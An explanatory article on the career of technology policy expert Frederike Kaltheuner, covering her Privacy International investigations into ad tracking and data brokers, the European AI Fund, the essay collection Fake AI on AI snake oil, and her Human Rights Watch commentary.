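# Frederike Kaltheuner: career and work in technology policy

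## Who is Frederike Kaltheuner, and what did she do at Privacy International?

Frederike Kaltheuner is a German technology policy expert who works on corporate surveillance, human rights and European policy on artificial intelligence (AI). By 2017 she had joined Privacy International, a London charity that campaigns and goes to court over surveillance, where she eventually led the work on what companies do with people's data. She later worked at a European grant-making fund, Human Rights Watch and then the AI Now Institute, a research organisation in New York. The AI Now Institute's profile of her gives few years, so the table marks several posts as undated.

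| Post | Organisation | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Research associate, DATACTIVE | University of Amsterdam | 2016 |
| Transatlantic Digital Fellow | Global Public Policy Institute and New America | 2016 |
| Policy officer | Privacy International | in post in 2017 |
| Head of the Data Exploitation programme | Privacy International | in post in 2018 |
| Director for corporate exploitation | Privacy International | undated |
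| Fellow | Mozilla Foundation | undated |
| Founding director | European AI Fund, now the European AI and Society Fund | undated |
| First technology and rights director | Human Rights Watch | undated |
| European AI policy work | AI Now Institute | undated |
| Special adviser | Vice-President of the European Commission | undated, place in the sequence uncertain |
| Consultant | her own firm | undated |

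### Education and early work

Kaltheuner earned a bachelor's degree in liberal arts at University College Maastricht, focusing on philosophy and politics, and spent 2010–2011 as a visiting student in the philosophy department of Boğaziçi University in Istanbul. She then earned a master's degree in Internet Science at Oxford. She held a scholarship from the German National Merit Foundation from 2008 to 2013.

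In 2016 she was a research associate with DATACTIVE, a research collective at the University of Amsterdam, and held a fellowship on cybersecurity and platform regulation with two think tanks, one in Berlin and one in Washington. She also worked with the Centre for Internet and Human Rights. Some of her early work was journalism. According to *Frederike Kaltheuner*, her speaker biography for the 2017 re:publica conference in Berlin, she had been a technology reporter and worked in the research and development department of an online newspaper. The AI Now Institute also lists her contributions to the French-German *Philosophie Magazin* and the pilot of a programme for German national television.

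Kaltheuner began at Privacy International by working on "connected spaces", meaning homes, streets and other places full of networked devices. A year later, according to Privacy Conference 2018's *Frederike Kaltheuner* (2018), she led the Data Exploitation programme and developed the charity's positions on data privacy and security. Privacy International uses "data exploitation" to mean collecting and using people's data in ways they cannot see, expect or control. Her last title there was director for corporate exploitation. She and Nele Obermüller published a book in German on data and justice in 2018. According to the AI Now Institute, she has also given expert evidence in the European Parliament, the House of Lords and the Belgian Federal Parliament. The institute gives no dates or subjects, so she may have given some of that evidence in later jobs.

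### Privacy, data protection and the gap between them

Most of her work at Privacy International centered on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 25 May 2018. The law requires anyone who uses personal data to have a legal basis for it, such as consent. It also gives people rights over their data, including the right to see it and to have it corrected or erased. Each country's data protection authority, a public regulator, enforces the rules.

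The practices at issue were profiling and data broking. Profiling means inferring a person's traits, interests or likely behaviour from data about them. Data brokers gather personal data from sources such as shops, public records and browsing histories, and sell it or the profiles they build from it. Before the law took effect, Kaltheuner and the legal scholar Elettra Bietti wrote *Data is power* (2017), which proposed what official guidance on how the law applies to profiling and automated decisions should contain to give people the strongest protection.

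She explained her view of privacy more fully in *It's about human dignity and autonomy*, a 2018 interview by Behroz, Stegemann and Rosinski. She argued that people want to set boundaries around their bodies, homes, belongings and communications, and to negotiate who they are to others, and that privacy enables them to do so. On this view, privacy is not the opposite of sharing, and it covers much more than the settings on a social network. She pointed out that Facebook put targeted advertising under "ad settings" rather than in its privacy settings.

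Privacy and data protection overlap, but each covers things the other does not. The right to move one's data to a competitor, for instance, has little to do with privacy. Data protection is also "organised around the individual", but many newer harms affect groups or whole sections of society. Kaltheuner's example was emotion detection in public spaces. A camera that detects the mood of a passing crowd may never identify anyone. The people in the crowd would then have no file to inspect or correct, even though the system had watched all of them.

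Kaltheuner argued that a general data protection law works better than laws for single sectors. A country can protect medical records strictly, as the United States does, and a company can still infer an illness from browsing and shopping, whereas a general law covers both. She did criticize data protection law for its reach and, above all, its enforcement.

### One week in Quantcast's files

In 2018 Kaltheuner used her right under data protection law to ask Quantcast for the data it held about her. Quantcast is a San Francisco advertising company that claims to collect audience data across more than 100 million websites. She described the response in Privacy International's *I asked an online tracking company for all of my data*.

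One week of data on Kaltheuner filled more than 5,300 rows and 46 columns with web addresses, times, IP addresses, cookie identifiers and browser details. The entries showed to the minute when she viewed particular pages, including a news story on facial recognition in Thailand at 15:10 on 18 April and a CNN Money story on her phone two evenings later. Anyone with the file could tell that she worked on privacy and security, and what she was working on at a given moment.

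Quantcast had also guessed her gender, age, education and household income, and the number and ages of any children at home. It had put her into more specific categories, whose names suggested to her that they came from data brokers, credit agencies and a card company. Some were close. A Mastercard category was for spending on travel and leisure in Canada, where she had recently been for work. Another was for frequent purchases in bagel restaurants, and she could remember one night out that might explain it. Acxiom, a data broker, listed her among "Alcohol at Home Heavy Spenders", possibly because she had once shopped for a birthday party. Experian put her in "World-Class Wealth", which she could not explain. Affinity Answers associated her with buyers of nappies and baby wipes, which she called "very, very wrong".

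She argued that accurate and inaccurate profiles both do harm. An accurate profile lets someone target vulnerable people, as when a Massachusetts advertising company sent anti-abortion messages to "abortion-minded women" while they were in hospital. An inaccurate one matters when it is used in a serious decision. She noted that Durham police had fed Experian's marketing categories into a tool that predicted whether suspects would reoffend.

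The file shows how much data Quantcast held on Kaltheuner, who had never dealt with the company directly. One person's file is not enough to determine how often Quantcast guessed correctly, and the category names are weak evidence of where the guesses came from. Quantcast claimed her consent for every link in the file. She assumed she had clicked "I ACCEPT" somewhere, on a pop-up that hid the alternative behind small print and a list of hundreds of companies. Quantcast supplied such pop-ups to websites and advertised a 90 percent consent rate. Kaltheuner saw that figure as a sign of manipulative design, since the GDPR requires consent to be freely given, specific and unambiguous.

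### Seven complaints

In November 2018 Privacy International took the same argument to regulators in France, Ireland and the United Kingdom. Its *Our complaints against Acxiom, Criteo, Equifax, Experian, Oracle, Quantcast, Tapad* names two data brokers (Acxiom and Oracle), three advertising technology companies (Criteo, Quantcast and Tapad) and two credit reference agencies (Equifax and Experian). The evidence came from the companies' own websites and from more than 50 requests like Kaltheuner's, according to Decision Marketing's *Irish data regulator launches inquiry into adtech giant*. Privacy International alleged that the companies had no valid legal basis for what they did and broke GDPR principles including fairness, transparency and accuracy.

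The complaint against Criteo went furthest. The Paris company uses cookies to follow people across websites and shows them adverts for things they are likely to buy. The Austrian privacy group noyb also complained about Criteo, because users had no proper way to withdraw consent, and the French authority, the CNIL, widened the investigation from there. noyb dates both complaints to December 2018, but Privacy International dates its own to November. On 15 June 2023 the CNIL fined Criteo €40 million. According to Privacy International's *Global AdTech Company CRITEO fined €40 million in France*, the CNIL reduced the fine from a proposed €60 million after a hearing at which Criteo pointed to its profit of only €10 million in 2022.

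Criteo appealed, arguing mainly that its partner websites were responsible for collecting consent, and that the identifiers it gave users were not personal data because they were pseudonyms it could not tie to a named person. France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, rejected both arguments on 4 March 2026. According to PPC Land (2026), the court held that a company relying on consent must be able to prove at any time that users consented, whoever collected the consent. It also found that Criteo had linked the pseudonyms to IP addresses, locations, purchases and sites visited, so at least some users could be identified without disproportionate effort. The judges confirmed that when users asked for erasure, Criteo had stopped showing them personalised adverts but had kept their data and continued using it to improve its algorithms.

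Lawyers have criticized the ruling over the size of the fine. Peter Craddock, a data lawyer, objected that the judges found only "some" people identifiable but justified the full €40 million by the scale of the operation, which involved more than 370 million identifiers. He thinks regulators should test a sample. His objection to the amount is reasonable, but it weakens the findings on consent and erasure much less, because they stand regardless of how many of the identifiers can be linked to people.

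On 2 May 2019 the Irish Data Protection Commission (2019) opened a statutory inquiry into Quantcast "arising from a submission" by Privacy International. It was to examine whether the company's profiling and targeted advertising complied with the GDPR, along with its transparency and how long it kept data. The outcome is not known. Ailidh Callander, the charity's legal officer, welcomed the inquiry and said in a Privacy International press statement that the real test of the GDPR would be its enforcement.

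Quantcast replied that it was cooperating and was confident that it complied. It wrote that it had chosen from the start not to collect names or contact details, and that it made its predictions from random user IDs. A similar defence later failed for Criteo in France, though a French ruling does not bind the Irish regulator. The Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists one large cross-border inquiry that ended in 2025, into TikTok, and three that reached a key stage, into X, TikTok and Meta. Quantcast is in neither list, and it is uncertain whether its inquiry is still open.

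Experian largely won its dispute with the United Kingdom's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). The ICO had ordered the company to change how it handled personal data, but Experian appealed and a first tribunal mostly sided with it. The ICO then appealed to the Upper Tribunal and lost on 22 April 2024, in *Information Commissioner v Experian Ltd* (2024). The dispute was mainly about transparency, including what a company must tell people when it obtains their data from someone else, as data brokers ordinarily do. Privacy International can take little credit or blame for the case, because the ICO's investigation appears to have begun in July 2018, some months before the complaint. The outcomes for Acxiom, Oracle, Equifax and Tapad are not established.

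### Thirty-four Android apps

Kaltheuner's other large project of 2018 was about the data that Android apps send to Facebook. Researchers at Oxford had scanned 959,000 apps and found that 42.55 percent contained code that could send such data. Because that code may never run, Privacy International tested 34 of the 1,000 most installed of these apps to see what data actually left the phone. Each had between 10 and 500 million installs, and the testers favoured well-known apps and apps on sensitive subjects such as health and religion. Privacy International published the results in *How Apps on Android Share Data with Facebook* (2018), and Kaltheuner presented them that December with her colleague Christopher Weatherhead at the Chaos Communication Congress, a yearly hacker conference in Germany.

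Apps encrypt what they send, so the testers intercepted the traffic with mitmproxy, a free program that poses as Facebook's server, decrypts each message, records it, encrypts it again and passes it on. This worked because they had set the phone, a Nexus 5, to trust the program's certificate. For each app, they started from a clean copy of the phone's contents, installed the app, used it for up to 320 seconds while recording the screen, and then wiped the phone. The tests ran from August to December.

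The main finding was that "at least 61 percent" of the apps sent data to Facebook as soon as someone opened them, whether or not that person had a Facebook account. Press reports gave the number as 23 apps, but 23 of 34 is 68 percent, and 61 percent would be about 21 apps. The figure of 23 also comes from the study, where it is the only whole count Privacy International gives. It covers apps that sent Facebook data on when a user opened and closed them and what device the user had. So 23 is the figure to use for the apps that shared this data, and "at least 61 percent" is a cautious minimum.

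The first message usually reported only that Facebook's software development kit, ready-made code that developers build into their apps, had started up. The apps sent it along with the phone's model, language and time zone, and the Google advertising ID, a code unique to each user that lets companies combine data from different apps. The names of the apps alone can then reveal personal details. Someone with a Muslim prayer app, a period tracker, a job search app and a children's game is probably a Muslim woman who is looking for work and has children.

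A few apps sent far more data. KAYAK, a travel search app, sent the airports, dates, ticket class and number of children from users' flight searches.

Opting out of personalised advertising did not stop the flight search app Skyscanner from sending user data. Kaltheuner and Weatherhead (2018), in *How Facebook tracks users on Android*, showed two messages from the app, one sent with personalised advertising on and one with it off. Both contained the advertising ID and details of the search, and the second also contained a marker that the user had opted out. Google called Privacy International's account of the setting inaccurate, because its rules forbid apps to use the ID for advertising profiles once a user has switched personalisation off. Privacy International replied that a rule on use does not stop collection, and the recorded messages support that narrower point.

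Facebook replied that developers were responsible for obtaining consent. On 28 June 2018, about five weeks after the GDPR took effect, it had also given them a way to delay the automatic messages. But Facebook conceded that before then, developers who switched off automatic logging could not switch off the start-up signal, which was the data the testers had observed. The delay option also required a recent version of the kit, and in December Skyscanner and Spotify were still using older ones. The kit sent data by default, and many developers had probably left that setting unchanged.

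Intercepting messages cannot show what Facebook did with the data. The company had told the US Senate that it built no profiles of people without accounts and did not use app data to target adverts at them. A member of the charity's staff asked Facebook for everything it held under the test phone's advertising ID. After nearly two months and several reminders, Facebook replied that it could find nothing. The 61 percent figure is not an estimate for Android apps in general, because the testers chose from a list of apps already likely to contact Facebook and picked them partly for their sensitivity.

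The AI Now Institute credits her team's investigations with making some of the world's most downloaded apps change their practices. But when Privacy International repeated the test in March 2019, several major apps were still sending data without consent, Dalul reported in *Major Android apps are still sending data to Facebook without your consent*. Toulas named Duolingo, Indeed, Yelp and Muslim Pro among them in *Popular Android Apps Continue Sending User Data to Facebook Despite Controversy*. Later in 2019, the charity examined 136 web pages about mental health for third-party trackers, code that sends data about visitors to companies other than the one running the site, and it later retested the pages.

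## What did she do after Privacy International, and what do her books argue?

Kaltheuner next held a tech policy fellowship at the Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit parent of the company that makes the Firefox browser. The Heinrich Böll Foundation, a German political foundation, dates the fellowship to 2019–2020. According to *Increasing Momentum Around Tech Policy*, Mozilla started the programme so that people who knew government and internet policy well could work independently for a year with support from its policy staff. Kaltheuner's main known project from the fellowship is *Fake AI*, a collection of essays on exaggerated claims about AI, in which she thanked Mozilla for "the luxury of time and space to think". She continued working on the book after the fellowship, interviewing one of its main contributors in January 2021, and it came out later that year.

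### The European AI Fund

The European AI Fund (2020) announced its launch that September. It aimed to give civil society groups more influence over European AI policy while the European Commission, the EU's executive, was planning the continent's "digital transformation". Seven foundations funded it: the Charles Stewart Mott Foundation, the King Baudouin Foundation, Luminate, Mozilla, the Oak Foundation, the Open Society Foundations and Stiftung Mercator. The Network of European Foundations hosted it. Mozilla therefore backed both of Kaltheuner's jobs in this period, and its executive director, Mark Surman, co-chaired the Fund's board with Swee Leng Harris of Luminate.

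The Fund began with a €1 million open call for applications. Some of the money was for groups that already worked on AI and automated decisions. The rest was meant to help organisations new to AI whose members would be affected by it, such as consumer groups, racial justice organisations and trade unions, build their own expertise. The European Patients' Forum, which received funding, explained in *About the NEF Fund* that AI had significant implications for patients and the health sector.

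The launch announcement calls Kaltheuner "Interim Fund Manager". By the time *Fake AI* appeared she was the Fund's director, and later biographies call her its founding director. How much say she had over individual grants is unclear. In December 2021 the European AI Fund published *How to fund public interest work around AI in Europe?*, a long study that mapped the organisations working on AI, the funding they needed and what other foundations were already paying for. She may have left by then, since she was at Human Rights Watch in 2022.

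Most of the growth of the Fund, now called the European AI & Society Fund, came after her time there. By June 2023, 14 foundations were contributing and 30 organisations were receiving support, according to the Fund's review (European AI & Society Fund, 2023). It has since raised €10 million from 18 partners in 18 months, according to its announcement, *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI*.

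### Adviser to the European Commission

Kaltheuner also served as a special adviser to a Vice-President of the European Commission. A 2022 re:publica biography lists this among the posts she held before Human Rights Watch. Her biographies do not say which Vice-President she advised, when, or on what subject.

Special advisers work about 25 days a year on average, paid or unpaid, according to the European Commission (2026), so Kaltheuner could easily have done the work alongside her job at the Fund. They must declare that the role does not conflict with their other activities. The legal scholar Anu Bradford, a current special adviser, advises Vice-President Henna Virkkunen on digital regulation and the geopolitics of AI. Kaltheuner's title alone is not evidence that she influenced any particular law.

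### The books

Kaltheuner and Nele Obermüller wrote *Datengerechtigkeit* ("data justice"), which Nicolai Publishing published in 2018. Kaltheuner's biographies describe it only as a book about the relationship between data and justice, which isn't enough to tell what it argues.

Around the time of the Mozilla fellowship, the Heinrich Böll Foundation announced that Oxford University Press would publish her book on technological injustice. The book does not seem to have appeared. Her 2026 biography for re:publica lists only two books, *Datengerechtigkeit* and *Fake AI*.

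Meatspace Press, a small publisher, released *Fake AI* in 2021 under a licence that allows non-commercial sharing. It has 206 pages and 23 contributors, including Kaltheuner.

| Contributors | Piece |
|---|---|
| Frederike Kaltheuner | This book is an intervention |
| Arvind Narayanan, interviewed by Kaltheuner | AI snake oil, pseudoscience and hype |
| Abeba Birhane | Cheap AI |
| Deborah Raji | The bodies underneath the rubble |
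| Frederike Kaltheuner | Who am I as data? |
| Razvan Amironesei, Emily Denton, Alex Hanna, Hilary Nicole, Andrew Smart | The case for interpretive techniques in machine learning |
| Serena Dokuaa Oduro | Do we need AI or do we need Black feminisms? |
| James Vincent | How (not) to blog about an intelligent toothbrush |
| Alexander Reben | Learn to take on the ceiling |
| Gemma Milne | Uses (and abuses) of hype |
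| Crofton Black | Talking heads |
| Adam Harvey | What is a face? |
| Andrew Strait | Why automated content moderation won't save us |
| Tulsi Parida, Aparna Ashok | Consolidating power in the name of progress |
| Favour Borokini, Ridwan Oloyede | When fintech meets 60 million unbanked citizens |
| Fieke Jansen, Corinne Cath | Algorithmic registers and their limitations as a governance practice |
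| Aidan Peppin | The power of resistance |

Several contributors write from their own work. Vincent, a journalist, describes receiving a press pitch for an AI toothbrush, and Strait used to moderate content for Google. Kaltheuner and five other contributors discussed the book in February 2022 at the Oxford Internet Institute event *Fake AI, pseudoscience, snake oil and hype* (2022).

### Hype, pseudoscience and snake oil

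In the introduction to *Fake AI*, Kaltheuner (2021) acknowledged that AI could by then recognise objects in pictures at least as well as people could. She argued that companies and some researchers were using successes like this to support very different claims, for example that software could detect a person's criminality, personality or sexual orientation. Companies were selling such products to police forces, border agencies and human resources departments. But success at recognising objects gives no reason to expect success at predicting how someone's life will go. Following Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, she called the use of AI to predict any social outcome "fundamentally dubious".

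The word "AI" adds to the confusion. Computer scientists use it for a set of related techniques, mostly machine learning, in which a program finds statistical patterns in data. The public uses it for almost anything, so the reputation of one technique affects how people judge others. Narayanan told her that companies now sell as AI what people twenty years earlier would have called regression, which means fitting a formula to past data. They also skip checking whether the formula works, which a statistician would insist on.

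Kaltheuner wanted people to distinguish between snake oil, pseudoscience and hype. Snake oil is a commercial product whose seller claims that AI solves a problem for which it is badly suited or useless. Pseudoscience bases scientific claims on unsound assumptions, as in papers that claim to identify criminals from photographs of faces. Headlines, investors and advertising feed the hype, or inflated expectations, around both. A company that built a product on one of those papers and advertised it as proven would be guilty of all three. In a talk on the book at the 2022 re:publica conference, she also said that some products labelled "AI" may not contain any.

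Narayanan added a category that the introduction lacks, "misguided research". His example was election forecasting, which he considered careful and statistically sound, but he complained that the forecasters had stopped asking whom their work helps. He admitted that he kept refreshing the forecasts himself because uncertainty is so uncomfortable.

In her essay, Birhane calls such systems "cheap AI" because, when the claims are false, the makers risk criticism at most, while the people being judged may face discrimination or worse. She also objects to treating these systems as hypotheses that deserve a fair test, because she thinks even testing them gives too much credit to the idea that trustworthiness or sexual preference is a fixed trait visible in a face.

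Kaltheuner attributed the persistence of fake AI to real excitement about the technology, large investments and a naive faith that technology will save us. Narayanan gave a more specific explanation, starting with the buyers. An employer with a thousand applications for two jobs cannot read them all carefully, and nobody is good at predicting who will do well in a job. Beyond some basic tests of competence, he thinks, hiring is "essentially a lottery". A tool sold as a cheap way to rank everyone and reduce bias then looks like a bargain. The seller can measure the reduction in bias fairly easily, but it is much harder to show that the chosen candidates do better than the rejected ones would have done, and the buyer may not want to know. He suggested that governments buy bad tools because their procurement staff lack the expertise to judge them.

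Kaltheuner asked whether AI snake oil sells best where a market is broken or where people want a certainty that does not exist. Narayanan was reluctant to generalise, but he later came close to her view. In an interview with Tech Policy Press, Justin Hendrix described the appeal of AI snake oil to "broken institutions" as one of Narayanan's big ideas.

### Why predicting lives is different

Narayanan's argument rests on a distinction between three kinds of task, which he set out in a 2019 talk, *How to recognise AI snake oil*. The first is perception, such as transcribing speech or identifying what is in a photograph. The right answer already exists, so developers can collect millions of correct examples and check the software against them. The second is automating judgment, such as deciding whether a post is hate speech. People can read the post, but they may disagree about the rule or how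 it applies. The third is predicting social outcomes, such as who will commit a crime, drop out of school or succeed in a job. AI Snake Oil's *A sneak peek into the book*, by Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives two reasons why this is harder. The outcome has not happened yet, so there is nothing to check the answer against, and the data needed for a good prediction is often impossible to collect.

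Narayanan's favourite evidence was the Fragile Families Challenge, which his Princeton colleague Matthew Salganik led. The organisers gave hundreds of participants unusually rich data on "at-risk" children, gathered over about a decade. The participants used the best machine learning methods of the time to predict outcomes six years later from a child's circumstances. Narayanan told Kaltheuner that no team did significantly better than random guessing on any outcome. Just before that, he had described the general finding from such studies more cautiously, saying that the predictions are barely better than random and not much better than a simple regression with a few variables. The cautious version is safer and is enough for his argument. If so many people with such good data could hardly improve on a simple formula, a company selling a complicated one should have to produce evidence that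 it works.

The Challenge is good evidence that complex AI adds little to simple statistics in this kind of task. It doesn't show whether people would predict any better because, at least as Narayanan described it, it did not compare the software with a judge, teacher or recruiter. Narayanan thought hiring was so arbitrary that even an elaborate random number generator might improve on it. That supports using a simple rule or an honest lottery more than it supports trusting the recruiter.

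Sellers often answer such doubts with an accuracy figure, but Narayanan explained why these figures mean little on their own. Whoever runs the test chooses the cases, and easy cases produce a high score. If 5 percent of a group will reoffend, a program that predicts nobody will is 95 percent accurate but useless. In a related problem, developers of medical software often train a program on some of a hospital's records and test it on others, but the program may fail at another hospital with different patients. Narayanan advised journalists to ask how often a system raises false alarms and what would happen if someone used it in practice.

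Kaltheuner pressed Narayanan on a common reply from policymakers, that AI may not be able to infer something like sexual orientation today but might in future. She thought the real question was who has the authority to define who a person is, rather than accuracy. This fits her 2018 view of privacy, which included people's freedom to negotiate who they are to others. Narayanan agreed that some uses are objectionable whether or not they work. He separated three complaints: that a system is biased, that it is inaccurate, and that nobody should be using it for that purpose. He said his talk had covered only inaccuracy.

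### What has held up since 2021

The book appeared about a year before ChatGPT, and its forecasts about AI in general have aged badly. Kaltheuner believed that AI was on the "downward slope" of its hype cycle, partly because it had played such a small role in the response to Covid-19. Public interest and investment have since grown enormously. She also wrote that "we are not heading towards" artificial general intelligence, meaning a system that can handle almost any intellectual task. Narayanan compared pursuing it with then-current methods to trying to reach the moon with a taller and taller ladder. People still disagree about what would count as general intelligence, but a single model can now write prose, program, interpret images and prove new theorems. Much of that came from extending methods that existed in 2021. Narayanan's rule that only researchers make discoveries is also out of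 date.

The claims about predicting people's lives have held up much better. In Princeton University's *AI hope versus hype* (2023), after ChatGPT's release, Narayanan said that AI's ability to predict the future was not improving. He and Kapoor turned the argument into a 2024 book, also called *AI Snake Oil*. In an extract in Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Professor Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor Explain AI*, they go further than the 2021 interview and say that predictive AI will probably never work. The book also sorts AI differently, into prediction, generation and content moderation, according to The New Republic's *AI Scams Are the Point*. This puts systems like ChatGPT in a separate category. More recently, Fortune reported that Narayanan does not consider generative AI useless, and that his criticism was never that workers should refuse to use it.

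"Probably never" is a forecast that one challenge using pre-2021 methods cannot prove. The better reason to believe it is that a person's life depends on events that nobody recorded, such as an illness, a new teacher or a factory closing. A more powerful model can find patterns that an older one missed, but only in the data it has. However, forecasting how millions of people will vote is easier than forecasting what one of them will do, and Narayanan never called election forecasters unscientific. Kaltheuner's phrase "any social outcome" is therefore too broad. The argument is strongest for decisions about individuals, which worried her most.

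Inferring character from a face is a separate case, because the trait exists now, if it exists at all. Better image recognition might find real correlations between photographs and how people describe themselves, but it would not show that trustworthiness has a fixed physical form, which is the assumption Birhane attacked. It also would not answer Kaltheuner's objection about who gets to define a person, which would become more urgent if the system were more accurate.

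Some of the essays in Kaltheuner's collection are about power and oversight rather than fake AI in the strict sense, and teaching buyers to spot snake oil would not solve the problems they describe. Parida and Ashok describe an Indian conglomerate that planned an app to advise farmers and connect them to buyers. The company already owned the country's largest supermarket chain and telecom service, so it could have controlled the farmers' whole route to market. That danger would be greater if the app worked well. Borokini and Oloyede cite a study of 22 Nigerian loan apps, seven of which openly used AI to judge borrowers. Only one mentioned profiling in its privacy notice, as the law requires. Borokini and Oloyede fear that such apps would rank people without a smartphone as bad risks and exclude the people they promised to include. Jansen and Cath examine the public registers of AI systems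 that Amsterdam and Helsinki launched in 2020. Each had only five entries, and neither mentioned the known uses in welfare and policing.

Peppin's closing essay warned that hype and harm together could turn the public against AI and bring on another "AI winter", a period with little funding or progress. He compared AI to nuclear power, which lost support and investment after the Chernobyl disaster in 1986 and saw little new activity until the mid-2000s. No AI winter has followed so far, but the public has turned against AI as he warned. Fortune describes mounting hostility, which Narayanan traces to fears about jobs, powerful technology companies, the influence of billionaires and the environment. Most of those fears apply even if AI works, and some are stronger because it does.

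## What did she do at Human Rights Watch?

Kaltheuner was the first director of the technology and human rights division at Human Rights Watch, which investigates abuses around the world and presses governments and companies to end them. The organization launched the division in 2022, and she was its director by 4 May that year, when Common Dreams (2022) quoted her in that role. According to the Atlantic Council, she still held the post in June 2023, when she sat on a panel about transparency reporting at RightsCon, a digital rights conference in Costa Rica. Human Rights Watch now describes her in its biography as the division's former director, but exactly when she joined and left is uncertain.

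### A new division with older work

Human Rights Watch had worked on technology for years before Kaltheuner became what re:publica calls the division's "inaugural" director. Its work on AI went back to about 2018, according to Human Rights Watch's *Pandora's Box* (2023), and Deborah Brown had been writing for it about large platforms and a proposed UN cybercrime treaty since 2020. Kaltheuner's job was to lead this kind of work as a separate division. In *Elon Musk, Twitter, and Human Rights*, a Human Rights Watch interview from May 2022, she explained that the organisation made the change because it wanted to focus more on how powerful actors, including the dominant platforms, use technology to change societies, and how this affects people's rights.

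Brown was a senior researcher who had led a global network's advocacy at the United Nations. She later became deputy director of the division, now called Technology, Rights, and Investigations, according to her Human Rights Watch profile, *Deborah Brown*. Anna Bacciarelli, a program manager, started Amnesty International's global program on AI, according to her profile, *Anna Bacciarelli*. She then led grants on AI at the Open Society Foundations, one of the original backers of the European AI Fund.

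Kaltheuner's own known publications from 2022 are two short commentaries, an interview and an essay with two colleagues. None is a long investigation like those she worked on at Privacy International. She seems to have been mainly a manager and a public voice for the division.

### Starting from a right

Human Rights Watch takes a rights-based approach, which means judging and regulating technology by its effects on legally recognised human rights. This involves asking which right a technology affects, who is responsible and what they must do about it. Governments have duties under human rights treaties. For companies, Kaltheuner relied on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which call on businesses to respect rights and remedy abuses they cause or contribute to. The principles are not legally binding, and her proposals usually included legislation. Most of the technologies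 she criticised in 2022 did what their sellers promised, unlike the snake oil in *Fake AI*.

In May 2022 Vice reported that its journalists had paid just over $160 for a week of data on visitors to Planned Parenthood clinics, which provide abortions in the United States. The data showed where visitors came from, how long they stayed and where they went next. In Human Rights Watch's *How Data Targets People Seeking Abortion* (2022), Kaltheuner pointed out that stalkers, foreign governments and anti-abortion activists could buy such data too. She thought the right to privacy depends on people being able to choose how and with whom they share their data. Phone app users often cannot make that choice because privacy policies are missing or impossible to understand.

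Kaltheuner said that buyers can combine the data with other records to identify people, although companies in this market usually say it is anonymous. The clinic data was aggregated into totals for groups of visitors, which makes identification harder, but it can still be possible when a group is small, such as a single visitor from a small town.

She asked Congress for a federal data protection law that would cover advertisers, data brokers and the sharing of data with intelligence agencies. It would also require companies to assess how their operations affect human rights. Congress passed no such law in 2022 or 2023. SafeGraph did stop selling the clinic data, but it announced this on 4 May, the day before her article appeared, so the decision was due to the reporters' work and the outcry it caused.

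Seven weeks later the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, and old state abortion bans took effect again. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Damaging data* (2022) explained that people who sought abortions, or helped someone else get one, could now face punishment. This made limits on collecting data more important than limits on selling it, because a prosecutor can get a court order for records that a company has kept.

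### Twitter under Elon Musk

Kaltheuner gave an interview in May 2022, when Musk, a self-described "free speech absolutist", was about to buy Twitter. Her first objection was that no single person should control a service people use to follow the news and organise movements, especially in countries with little press freedom.

She also thought Musk misunderstood freedom of expression, which "is not an absolute right". Governments may restrict speech that incites violence, for example. Companies have more freedom than governments to limit speech, and she argued that they must sometimes do so to meet their human rights responsibilities. Online abuse disproportionately targets women and people of color and drives them off platforms, so fewer people may be able to speak if a company removes nothing.

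She recommended that companies follow the Santa Clara Principles, standards that civil society groups wrote for content moderation. A platform that follows them publishes how many posts it removes and accounts it suspends. It tells users why it took down their posts and lets them appeal in their own language. She wanted governments to provide "more democratic oversight", including regulation based on human rights standards. She generally welcomed the EU's Digital Services Act, though she had not seen its final text, and warned that vague platform laws elsewhere had led to censorship.

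She used Human Rights Watch's recent research on how platforms responded to the war in Ukraine to show how little outsiders know. Meta had changed its rules on Ukraine content daily in late March. Nobody outside the big platforms could find out how many of their moderators were fluent in Ukrainian, or whether the changes had worked.

Musk completed the purchase that October. The organisation's main criticism of his first weeks was Human Rights Watch's *Musk Chaos Raises Serious Rights Concerns Over Twitter* (2022). It came from Arvind Ganesan, the director for business and human rights, not from Kaltheuner, according to JURIST's *Musk ownership of Twitter appears 'outright alarming' for human rights, free speech* (2022). Among other things, Ganesan objected that Musk had dismissed nearly half the staff.

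Kaltheuner returned to the subject in December, after Twitter suspended at least seven journalists, including some from the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and CNN. They had written or tweeted about services that track aircraft, including Musk's private jet. Twitter had also banned 25 flight-tracking accounts, and Musk said that publishing his location in real time endangered his family. In Human Rights Watch's *Twitter's Suspension of Journalists Threatens Media Freedom* (2022), she argued that the suspensions could frighten other reporters and encourage governments that use platform rules to silence critics. She again wanted democratic oversight and rules that Twitter would apply openly and consistently.

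In May she had defended limiting speech for the sake of safety, and in December Musk gave safety as his reason. Her position was still consistent, because she objected to one man deciding such things on a whim. But the case for the journalists is much better than the case for the tracking accounts, and she went too far in claiming that any risk to Musk did not come from people's tweets. She conceded that flight data can be "tricky to interpret", so an account that interprets it for a large audience does make him easier to find. Her own work on data brokers had shown how much harm people can do by collecting scattered information in one place.

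### Are democracies' technologies more democratic?

Her most ambitious piece of 2022 was an essay for *Democracy Journal*. *Where Are the Techno-Democracies?* (Wang, Kaltheuner and Brown, 2022) examined the American claim that the United States and its allies offer a democratic alternative to Chinese technology. Maya Wang, the first author, was a China researcher at Human Rights Watch.

They did not treat the two countries as equivalent. They wrote that China's mass surveillance of its own citizens may have no precedent in modern history, and that the police who run it face few checks. In Xinjiang, where the government has cracked down on the Uyghurs, a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform flags people for things such as their phone suddenly going offline. Officers may then interrogate or detain them.

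Wang and her co-authors objected to how Washington had responded. President Trump's Clean Network program tried to keep Chinese companies out of telecoms networks, and President Biden set up a technology council with the EU based on "shared democratic values". They thought such language hid ordinary rivalry and protectionism. TikTok does threaten Americans' privacy, but anyone can buy sensitive data on almost everyone in the United States from brokers. They argued that a Trump administration that really cared about privacy would have made a federal privacy law a priority. This is a good argument that restricting TikTok leaves most of the privacy problem in place, but it is weaker evidence of motive, since a government can worry about a foreign rival's access to data and still neglect the domestic market.

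They also argued that technology is not safer for human rights just because it comes from a democracy. North American companies had reportedly helped build China's censorship and surveillance systems, and the United States had spied on its allies, including the German chancellor Angela Merkel. They wrote that the advertising business of some large American platforms depends on tracking people everywhere, which is "fundamentally incompatible with human rights". They added that building good values into a product cannot replace legal safeguards and oversight.

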